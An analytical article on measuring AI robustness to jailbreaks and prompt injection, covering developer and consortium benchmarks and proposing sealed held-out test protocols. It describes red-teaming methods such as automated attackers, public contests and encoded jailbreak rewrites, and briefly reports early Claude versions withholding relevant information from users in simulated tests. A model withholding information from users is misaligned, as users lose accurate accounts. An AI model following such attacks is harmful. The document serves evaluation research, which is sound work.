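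The replacement, called Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations with many turns, in several languages. OpenAI describes them as representative of real use, but it also designed the set to be harder. On threatening hate speech, its older model o4-mini avoided unsafe answers only 72.4% of the time. Most real conversations are presumably easy, so making the set harder requires some selection. In describing the set, OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the conversations, whether it kept them out of training or how often it ran the test.

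Collecting conversations on which the current model failed is an obvious way to find hard ones, but it can distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A, B and C each fail on 2% of all conversations. B is A's successor and shares half of A's failures, while C comes from another company and shares a tenth of them. On a test made up of A's failures, A has an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, B of 50% and C of 10%, although all three are equally safe in ordinary use. In practice, A's ASR would be somewhat lower because a model's answers vary from run to run, but the bias would remain. A developer who uses such a test to compare a new model with the one it replaces will usually see progress, even if the new model is no safer.

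OpenAI checked one of GPT-5's improvements against fresh data. It had trained the model to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) by scoring its answers to realistic conversations and using the scores as a reward. On a fixed test, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main version. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two measures differ, but a gain that came only from overfitting the fixed test would not have appeared in live traffic. Jailbreaks are harder to check this way because they are rare in ordinary conversations and the people who attempt them adapt.

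### Anthropic's 129 browser environments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes detailed results on prompt injection. It also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to train Claude to resist these attacks. A low attack success rate is therefore informative only if the test is separate from that training.

Anthropic has replaced its browser test several times. The version in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each web environment. Later models learned to withstand such attacks, and by the time of Opus 4.8, attacks in the then-current version almost never succeeded. Anthropic then worked with professional red-teamers, who found new attacks in more complex environments, and selected 129 environments that it kept out of training. Each attack gets ten attempts. The attack success rate against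 Opus 4.8 was near zero on the old test and 31.5% on the new one, but this difference is not a reuse gap, because Anthropic deliberately made the new test harder.

Opus 5 followed in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. The environments are almost certainly the same as before, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 repeats the earlier result for Opus 4.8, in which 31.5% of attempts succeeded and 81 environments were broken. The safeguards differ, however. The table gives results for models that reason before answering, which Anthropic calls "thinking".

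| Model | Model alone, attempts | Model alone, environments | Earlier safeguards, attempts | Auto mode, attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% | |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% | | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 7.0% | | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 8.5% | | 0% |

The zero is for Opus 5 in auto mode, which adds detectors that inspect incoming material for injected instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, Opus 5 followed 3.70% of the attacks, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. In auto mode there was almost no room to improve, since only one attempt in 1,290 had succeeded against Opus 4.8. The drop from 31.5% to zero reflects both a better model and the added safeguards.

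After a perfect result on 129 independent environments, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of environments, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to attacks developed in the same way. The red-teamers developed theirs against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against the other models. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 card that such attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. Nobody in this test adapted an attack to Opus 5 or to auto mode.

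Keeping the environments out of training prevents Claude from memorising them, but results on them can still guide later training. The Opus 4.8 card already listed scores for four models. A team that had seen Opus 4.8 fail in 63% of the environments could write training examples that resemble the successful attacks without copying them. Four exact scores on 129 items widen the guaranteed margin from 12 points to 30 under the feedback-bits bound.

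Opus 5's gains on other tests make it unlikely that Anthropic merely tuned it to this one. With thinking and no added safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding tasks and from 7.14% to 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a computer's graphical interface. But Anthropic had used those tests on earlier models.

Anthropic makes a broader promise about its alignment tests, which look for cooperation with misuse and for harmful behaviour the model initiates. Unless Anthropic notes an exception, these tests don't share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. A similar promise for prompt injection would exclude from training both the test environments and attacks closely related to those in the test.

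### Why Opus 4.8 was easier to attack

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on three of four prompt-injection tests when both models used thinking and had no added safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Origin of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, one attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% | Attacker trained against Opus 4.6 and older models |
| Computer use, one attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% | Attacker already used to test Opus 4.7 |
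| Tool use, 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% | People attacking earlier models |
| Browser, ten attempts averaged | 40.0% | 31.5% | People attacking Opus 4.7 |

Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 only on the browser test, whose attacks people had developed against Opus 4.7. Selecting a model's past failures would produce this pattern, so the result is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 was the more robust browser agent. Opus 4.8 also placed behind Opus 4.7 in a live contest that covered coding, tool use and browsing.

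Anthropic's explanation is a trade-off between robustness and false alarms. It reports that Opus 4.8 less often disrupts the user's task by mistaking harmless material for an injection, and it considers this a better balance. That may be right, but the card's prompt injection section gives no false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how much usefulness Anthropic gained in return.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had removed some of the training against prompt injections because it encouraged dishonesty. Early versions of Opus 4.5 had twice withheld relevant information from users in simulated tests, and Anthropic concluded that its measures against prompt injection were the best explanation. A model that has learned to ignore suspicious text may also fail to mention it. But Anthropic did not give this problem as the reason for the later regression.

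### An attacker trained on the test scenarios

For coding and computer use, Anthropic relies on Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains the coding version on 40 scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against new ones, with 200 attempts per scenario.

Here the attacker has seen the test, which should make the ASR higher than it would be on fresh scenarios. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive assumption, since real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and could be caught if they keep trying. But the attacker doesn't retrain against the new model, which should make the ASR lower, and the two errors may not cancel.

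A robustness score can depend heavily on the attacker's strength. Before the Opus 4.8 tests, the standard version of Shade couldn't find any successful attack on Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version, which broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of the 40 scenarios. If Anthropic had used only the standard version, it could have reported a near-perfect score.

Coding results for the same model also changed between system cards. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 and broke 13 scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 2.68% and 27 scenarios for Opus 5. The difference was larger for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Shade succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on Mythos 5 in July and 9.70% on Fable 5 in September.

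A likely cause is that the September tests kept classifiers switched on that pass risky-looking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had answered a third of the attempts on Opus 5 and failed at its earlier rate of 7.03%, the average would have been 2.7%, almost exactly the new figure. Fable 5's 9.70% is higher than either model's earlier rate with thinking, so rerouting could explain it only if Opus 4.8 often answered without thinking, where its rate was 17.44%.

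Gray Swan also found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let Claude 5 models think, because a default setting had changed. Comparing ASRs across cards therefore requires the same scenarios, attacker, safeguards and settings, and a reader who sees only the model's name and the percentage can't check any of these. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions in the series.

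### Attacks collected in public contests

Gray Swan also runs contests in which people try to break AI agents, and turns the successful attacks into benchmarks. Anthropic reported scores on one of these, Agent Red Teaming (ART), for several releases, then dropped it because Claude models had nearly perfect scores. ART's attacks were developed against earlier models and covered only tool use.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark for prompt injection. But in the browser environments, Mythos 5 without safeguards followed 29.7% of attacks, about five times as many as the older Mythos Preview.

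ART's successor is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, or IPI. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The version in the Opus 5 card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

The contests provide evidence that selecting past failures biases a benchmark. Anthropic reports that models targeted in a contest typically do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models, because contestants tailor attacks to their targets. In July it marked the score of one targeted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as not directly comparable. From September it left out all the targeted models. That removes the most obvious bias, though a model closely related to a target may still be at a disadvantage.

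Leaving out those models let Anthropic include attacks from newer contests, and the September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's ASR after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. If the benchmark weights all scenarios equally and the 28 old ones still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones must have averaged about 13.5%. The September test also allowed fallbacks to Opus 4.8, but these made little difference for Fable 5.1, where attacks succeeded on 0.06% of fallback runs and 0.07% of the others, so the new attacks are the more likely cause of the rise. Opus 5 may have been overfitted to the older attacks, or contestants may have become better at attacking, but we can't tell which from the published averages.

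An outside benchmark can also test a model trained against its developer's own attacker, as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. On the July version of IPI, the strongest GPT-5.6 variant had an ASR of 20.0% after 15 attempts, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Two smaller variants scored 30.4% and 43.9%. Any gain in robustness hardly transferred to these attacks. Training with GPT-Red may still have been useful, because GPT-5.5 may have had similar training and the contest attacks may be of a different kind. The comparison comes from a competitor, which tested its own models without special safeguards and the others through their public services.

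It isn't entirely clear how independent the benchmark is of the developers it ranks. Anthropic wrote in its July card that "we" selected the attacks and ran the test, but in its September card it credited Gray Swan with both. If a developer has a copy of the attacks, their secrecy depends on that developer's internal rules, as it would for the developer's own private test.

A live contest avoids reusing attacks. For Opus 4.8, Gray Swan held a one-week contest with cash prizes, 12 scenarios and several anonymous models. Each contestant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so no one could dominate the results by repeating a single trick. Contestants could adapt their attacks to the model's responses, which makes a contest a better test against adaptive attackers than replaying old prompts, but contests are expensive to repeat. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card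 while it was still setting up the equivalent contest for that model.

### MLCommons: the same requests before and after an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, withholds its attack prompts from the public to reduce overfitting and to avoid spreading usable attacks (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions.

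The benchmark compares each model with itself:

1. The testers choose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards.
2. They send the plain requests to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and record the share of safe answers.
3. They rewrite the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and send them again. The published results cover 11 techniques.
4. They judge both sets of answers by the same standard and subtract:

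resilience gap = safe share before the attack − safe share under attack

On average, 11.08% of answers were unsafe before the attack and 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which have at most 31 billion parameters. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the average gap for the five larger ones must have been slightly below zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests.

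Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for these odd results. The models might really be robust, or they might have failed to understand the rewritten requests. The automated judges or the way the models generated text could have affected the scores. A model might also refuse because it responds to the form of a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it, and developers can train a model to do this. Putting harmless requests through the same 11 techniques would test for this, since a model that responds only to the form will refuse those too.

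Chance is another possible explanation. With 264 requests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 8 percentage points for one model's unsafe rate, however many techniques the testers use. For a single hazard, with only 24 requests, the margin is 28 points. Comparing a model with itself reduces this noise, but small negative gaps could still be due to chance. The testers also chose the requests partly by how models had responded to them, which could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on which responses they favoured.

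The paired design does protect the gap from one kind of judge error. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to label safe answers unsafe. If a judge caught every unsafe answer but also flagged 10% of the safe ones, a true unsafe rate of 1.2% would appear as the reported 11.08%, and a true rate of 9.6% as the reported 18.65%. Most of the reported baseline would then be false alarms, but the true gap of 8.4 points would still be close to the reported 7.57. This protection fails if attacks change the judge's error rate, for example because answers to role-play prompts are harder to assess.

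Developers can train on the attack techniques used in the MLCommons benchmark even when its prompts are withheld. MLCommons takes these techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and doesn't invent new ones.

Test prompts are easier to keep secret with open-weight models, because an evaluator can run the models on its own computers. A commercial model usually runs on the developer's servers, so every test prompt passes through them, and keeping the prompts secret depends on what the developer does with its logs.

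The consortium's other benchmark, AILuminate, tests ordinary harmful requests without jailbreaks. MLCommons divides its prompts, more than 24,000 in each language, into a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can tune on the practice set as much as they like, then receive an overall grade and a grade for each hazard on the official set. If the division were random, the difference between a model's two scores would measure the reuse gap directly, as on Kaggle. Each official test still gives developers some feedback, especially through the hazard grades.

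MLCommons is independent of any one developer but not of the industry. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which make models, helped write the jailbreak benchmark.

### What each practice blocks

A private test can still become invalid if its items leak into training, its scores guide later choices, or the developer trains on the same attack families. The last column shows whether someone other than the developer controls the test.

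| Practice | Item leakage | Feedback leakage | Shared attack families | Developer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | Not stated in its description | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Anthropic's 129 browser environments | Blocked, by Anthropic's account | Not blocked, because successive models face the same set | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | Partly, depending on who holds the attacks | Partly, through new attacks | Partly, when contestants invent new kinds | Partly, since developers helped build it |
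| Live contest | Blocked for new attacks | Mostly blocked, if the scenarios are new too | Partly, for the same reason as IPI | Partly, since the developer decides whether to hold one |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Blocked for attack prompts | Limited in a first release, growing with reuse | Not blocked, because the techniques are known | Mostly blocked |
| AILuminate's official set | Blocked while the set stays private | Partly, by reporting grades | Does not apply, because it uses no jailbreaks | Mostly blocked |

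## Held-out protocols that would support a robustness claim

None of the private tests in use today blocks item leakage, feedback leakage and training on shared attack families at once. A developer could get closer by combining these tests' methods. The first step would be to decide what to keep out of training.

### What to hold out

The simplest method is to shuffle all the attack prompts and set some aside at random. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this overstated the performance of detectors that read a language model's internal activations and were trained on 18 datasets. With random splits, the detector for one Llama model had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the detector ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in 88 of every 1,000 pairs instead of 4. Holding out whole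 categories of attack lowered the AUC by another 2.8 points.

Eleven of the datasets held only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to classify it. Another classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. A random split is the weakest choice because it can't expose such shortcuts, and a good score on one supports a claim only about more prompts from the same files.

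Keeping a benchmark's attack strings out of training isn't enough to support a robustness claim if the benchmark's format stays in. *Passing the Test You Trained On* examined PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks on BIPIA but only 2.1% on another benchmark, AgentDojo. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, though only as short prompts. When the researchers hid these attacks in the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had seen and 55.8% of the others. Since having seen the attack text didn't help, PIGuard's much higher score on BIPIA apparently came largely from having seen the format.

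| Kept out of training | What a low attack success rate (ASR) supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | A claim about more prompts from the same files | The model relies on near-copies or signs of the source |
| Whole behaviours, with all their rewrites | A claim about new requests under the same attacks | A new attack method works |
| Whole sources | A claim about requests other people wrote | The sources copied from one another |
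| Attack families | A claim about those families | Another family uses a different mechanism |
| The attacker | A claim about that attacker, within its budget | A stronger attacker appears |
| Everything after a date | A claim about attacks from that period | Attackers move on |

The value of a family holdout depends on which families are chosen. A developer can guess the well-known ones, as Gallego warns about any short public list. Holding out a family also shows little if the remaining families share its mechanism. The detector that Nayan and colleagues tested lost almost no performance when they left a family out, because all four families shared a mechanism.

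Splitting by date keeps test attacks out of training, since nobody can train on an attack that doesn't exist yet. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Researchers can train a detector on the early months and test it on the later ones, but today's chatbots may well have seen all of the data. For current models, *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, took the latest training cutoff among its models, 31 January 2026, and added 30 days before any scored run. Only problems from 2 March onwards could enter the contest part of the test. The study limits its claim to what documented cutoffs can establish. In a red-team test, the relevant date is when the developer last changed the safeguards, which may be much later than the model's training cutoff.

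### Three sets and a log

The organiser first groups each request with its near-copies and all its rewrites, then divides the groups among three sets, keeping each group whole.

The developer can use the training pool without limit to build defences and attackers, but a low ASR on that pool does not support any claim about new requests.

The developer uses the development holdout to choose checkpoints and set thresholds. The developer never sees its items and gets only restricted answers, either through a mechanism such as Thresholdout or the Ladder or, for a set of ordinary size, as a fixed number of yes/no answers. With 1,000 requests and 20 yes/no answers, the feedback-bits bound gives a margin of 9.4 points, which is narrow enough to detect a defence that has only memorised the training pool but too wide to support most public claims.

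The sealed final set is for testing the robustness claim. Someone other than the developer keeps it and opens it once per release, after the developer has frozen the model, its filters and its settings. It should include at least one source and several attack families that are absent from the other two sets, and results should be reported separately for each. The developer cannot learn anything about which items are in the sealed set from the development holdout's answers, so the first test on the sealed set is as accurate as a test on fresh data.

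The organiser logs every query to either holdout, including runs the developer would prefer not to report. Each entry records who made the query, what answer they got, how many bits the answer contained, and the version of everything that can change the score. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, fixes the dataset, code, prompt and judge versions and the text-generation settings for each private run, and returns only aggregate scores.

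With this log, the organiser can calculate when to retire a set. A set of 3,000 independent requests can reveal 16 bits before the margin passes 5 points, and each exact score reveals 11.6 bits. The set can provide exact scores for only two releases, because by the third the developer would have received 23 bits. If the organiser announces only whether the ASR is below a fixed limit, the same set lasts for 17 releases.

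A held-out set should be retired as soon as it leaks. *Harness or Model?* describes detecting leaks by planting canary strings, unique pieces of text that a model could reproduce only if it had seen the files, but the researchers didn't run that check on the models they studied. The check could also miss a model that learned from a reworded copy without the string.

If the sealed test uncovers a dangerous weakness, the developer needs to see the attack to fix it, and keeping the attack secret to preserve the test would leave users exposed. The organiser should give the attack to the developer and then retire the whole set. Removing only the failed requests would leave the ones the model had already passed, which would inflate its next score. Retired sets can go into the training pool.

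Attackers need to be kept separate from the sealed requests just as defenders do, so nobody may use those requests to train an attacker, choose its settings or write its examples. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for MLCommons' attacks on about 15 requests that they left out of the benchmark, and they barred models that had helped to build the attacks from being test subjects. After the run they found that one test subject, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had generated prompts for one attack and helped them choose settings, so its measured drop in safety may be too large. For the next version they plan to compare the list of models used to build the attacks with the list of test subjects before testing.

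The MLCommons benchmark also shows why the organiser has to state the holdout unit. Its attack prompts are secret, but all 264 underlying requests came from a public practice set. A developer could have trained on them all, so the benchmark holds out only the wording of the attacks, not the behaviours they request. MLCommons intends to draw later requests from its private set.

### How large the final set must be

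Solving the feedback-bits bound for the number of requests gives

n = (b · ln 2 + ln(2/0.05)) / (2ε²)

Here b counts only the bits that reached the developer from this set, and ε is again the margin of error at 95% confidence. Gallego's paper includes a computer-checked proof of an equivalent bound, which takes Hoeffding's inequality as given.

A developer who expects no successful attacks needs far fewer requests. If a model's true ASR is 5% or more, the chance that none of n independent requests succeeds is at most 0.95^n. The developer's b bits could have led to 2^b different models, so by the union bound, 2^b · 0.95^n must be at most 0.05. The last column of the table gives the smallest n that satisfies this.

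| Bits of earlier feedback | Requests for a margin of 5 points | Requests for a margin of 10 points | Requests to show an ASR below 5%, if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 | 185 | 59 |
| 1 | 880 | 220 | 72 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 530 | 194 |
| 100 | 14,600 | 3,650 | 1,410 |

The small test is easy to fail by bad luck. A system with a true ASR of 1% would complete all 59 requests without a failure only 55% of the time.

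All these figures are for independent requests, which can be far fewer than the prompts in the file. MLCommons sent each model 264 requests under 11 attacks, or about 2,900 attack prompts. If a model treated all 11 versions of a request alike, those prompts would be equivalent to 264 independent requests. If the correlation between results on versions of the same request were 0.3, the formula for equal groups would give about 730. An organiser who hasn't measured the correlation should count requests rather than prompts.

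For a claim about new attack techniques, the independent units are the techniques. Even if MLCommons' 11 techniques were a random sample of all techniques, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 41 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would take about 740 unrelated techniques, far more than anyone could assemble. A developer can report how the system performed against each technique that was missing from training, but can't turn those results into a useful estimate for techniques in general.

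A larger test doesn't reduce judge error either. On 859 answers with human labels, MLCommons' automated judge missed 16.4% of the hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. If they did, a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, but the average measured under attack was 18.65%. Either the labelled answers were harder to judge than most, or the judge's errors vary a great deal between models. Organisers therefore need human labels on a random sample of answers from the final test itself. They can then rearrange the formula for judge error to estimate the true ASR:

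α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks (TPR) and wrongly flags 3% of safe answers (FPR), a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 8% corresponds to a true ASR of 5.7%. Uncertainty in the judge's two error rates adds to the margin of error.

### Separate attackers and harmless requests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attack sets often make defences against prompt injection look much stronger than they are against an adaptive attacker with a small query budget. The final test therefore needs attackers as well as prompts. A separate team builds several attack programs using requests outside the sealed set and models other than the one being tested, and freezes the programs before the organiser opens the set. Each program may then adapt its attacks to the defended system while it works on a sealed request. The request counts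 as broken if any program succeeds within the query budget.

The budget should state the number of queries per request, how much computing and expert time went into building the programs, what their builders knew about the defence, and whether the system could block an account after repeated attempts. The developer must not see the transcripts, because they reveal the requests and much more.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless partner on the same topic, and both have to go through the same attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced letters in JailbreakBench's requests with look-alike characters and told four small models that the text was encoded. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B refused 91%, which made Llama slightly safer by that measure. But Llama also refused 99% of the harmless requests, while Qwen refused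 30%. In plain text, both models had refused 92% of the harmful requests and about 10% of the harmless ones, so a test with only plain harmless requests would have missed that Llama refused nearly everything under the attack.

They also ran a condition in which the prompt announced an encoding but left the text unaltered. For two of the four models, the announcement caused most of the damage. Adding this condition helps an organiser tell whether a model reacts to the encoded text or to the announcement.

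### Renewing a used set

A protocol that retires its test sets needs a supply of new ones. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, showed how to produce them largely automatically:

1. Start from HarmBench's 200 standard requests.
2. Run existing attack methods on them against four small open-weight models. The researchers used four methods for single prompts and another four for conversations.
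3. Count how many of the four models each resulting prompt breaks.
4. Keep the 500 prompts that break the most.

The single-prompt set had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 81.8% on ten models not used to build it. Prompts chosen at random from the same pool reached 53.1%, and HarmBench's plain requests reached 18.4%. In a wider test on 13 such models, including OpenAI's o1, the ASR was above 60% for every model. The researchers then built a second set that shared no prompts with the first, and it ranked 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order as the first.

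Selecting prompts by their success against four models might bias the set against those models' relatives. To check, the researchers repeated the selection without the Llama models, and then without the Gemma model. The ASRs of the related models they tested changed by at most 1.6 points. That is reassuring for comparisons between models, but the ASR itself is still hard to interpret because of the selection. The 29-point difference between selected and random prompts comes entirely from step 4, so 81.8% doesn't estimate how often any natural population of attacks would succeed.

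Memorising the first set's prompts would not help a model on a rebuilt set. But the requests, attack methods and four models are the same, so training on the output of those methods would prepare a system for any number of rebuilt sets. These sets can therefore support a claim about new prompts from known methods. A claim about new requests also requires replacing the HarmBench requests, and a claim about new methods requires adding methods that appeared after the developer froze the system.

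The recipe makes it easy to add methods and models, though someone still has to invent the methods. The researchers found that each addition raised the set's success rate. They stress that their sets don't replace red teaming, and they left harmless requests for later work.

Prompts built against other models also have the usual weakness of replayed attacks. In one of the checks for bias, the set succeeded only 7.0% of the time against a version of Llama 3 trained to resist jailbreaks. The low rate may reflect real robustness, or only that prompts tuned on ordinary models don't suit this one. Testing with separate attackers that can adapt to the model would help settle which. The set is also smaller than it looks, because its 500 prompts cover only 155 of the 200 requests, which gives a margin of about 11 points at best.

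### Four objections

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that secrecy makes results hard for outsiders to check. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) responds that secrecy can be temporary, as it is for exam papers. Developers submit frozen models before the organisers reveal the tasks. The organisers publish a hash of the encrypted test, a short code that would change if someone altered the file, and fix the rules for repeating failed runs in advance. Task writers can't normally enter models in the same round. Afterwards, the organisers publish the tasks and scoring code. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) similarly suggests releasing items after an embargo, such as one evaluation cycle.

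Red-team tests can't follow this plan fully, because publishing everything would give people working attacks. An organiser could release most of the retired requests, along with the verdicts and the scoring rules, and show the attack prompts only to auditors. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors about those prompts.

Items can also leak through the tested company's servers. *GUIGuard-Bench* requires whoever runs the model to promise not to keep the private inputs or train on them, and says not to run the private test without an adequate guarantee. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, object that such promises rest on trust and don't rule out accidents. They instead used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it. The developer and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's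 software. Then the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted, and only aggregate results come out. In a pilot, they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way on some of AILuminate's private prompts.

This addresses leakage well, but it still requires trust. As Trask and colleagues explain, the guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against a user, or if the software has a security hole. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers' independence. An enclave also doesn't prevent feedback through scores. To test a whole product, the developer would have to put its filters and monitoring into the enclave along with the model.

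The objection about cost can be only partly answered, because nobody has found a cheap substitute for skilled people inventing new attacks. Automated attacks can be run on fewer requests. Three attack programs, each allowed 100 queries per request, could need 222,000 queries for 740 requests, but at most 17,700 for 59. An organiser could run fixed prompts on the full set and adaptive attackers on a random 59 of its requests, which would support a precise claim about the fixed prompts and a coarser one about the attackers. Methods like *Jailbreak Distillation* also do most of the computing when the benchmark is built, so several companies can share the cost.

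Replacing the test makes successive results hard to compare. MLCommons' average drop in safety under attack was 19.8 points in an early version of its benchmark and 7.57 in the latest. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The simplest remedy is to run both the previous and the new model release on the new sealed set, so that differences in difficulty between the old and new sets don't affect the comparison. Organisers who want a continuous series can run the old and new tests side by side for a while, as statisticians do when they update a price index. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), an economic index that relies on AI benchmarks, links them over a 90-day overlap. Linking works less well for red-team tests, because a model may have overfitted to the old set, and the link would then carry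 that error into the new results.

### Wording the claim

The organiser should decide before the test what result would count as passing. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of whether language models know Australian clinical policy, set a threshold of 90% in advance and compares the whole confidence interval with it. If the interval crosses the threshold, there is no verdict and more items are needed. A red-team test could use the same rule with a threshold of, say, 5%. Checking the results twice increases the risk of a wrong verdict by chance, so an organiser who may add requests should use 97.5% confidence for each check. That raises the number of requests from 740 to about 880.

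The table suggests wording for an invented system, "version 3". The percentages assume that the organisers have corrected for judge error.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark that the developer trained on | "Version 3 complied with 4 of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Its developer trained on these requests, so the result is not evidence about new ones." |
| Development holdout of 1,000 requests, after 20 yes/no answers | "The ASR was 4%. Allowing for earlier use of this set, we are 95% confident that the ASR on new requests from the same source is below 14%." |
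| Sealed set of 740 requests, on first use | "The listed attacks had an ASR of 3%. We are 95% confident that their ASR on new requests from the same source is below 8%." |
| Sealed attack families | "Three families that were absent from training had ASRs of 2%, 9% and 31%. We can't estimate the ASR for other families." |
| Separate attackers, 59 sealed requests | "Three attack programs, with 100 queries each per request, broke none of the 59. We are 95% confident that they would break fewer than 5% of new requests from the same source within that budget." |

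Each statement should come with the system's exact version and safeguards, its refusal rate on the harmless partners, and the number of earlier queries in the log. Results for single hazard categories need their own margins of error. Maple and colleagues decided not to publish each model's results by hazard because they couldn't yet give margins that included the judge's errors.

The table doesn't include wording for the claim that a system is robust to every attacker with a given budget, because no number of failed attacks can establish that. A developer can say who tried to break the system, how long they tried, what access they had, and that they failed.
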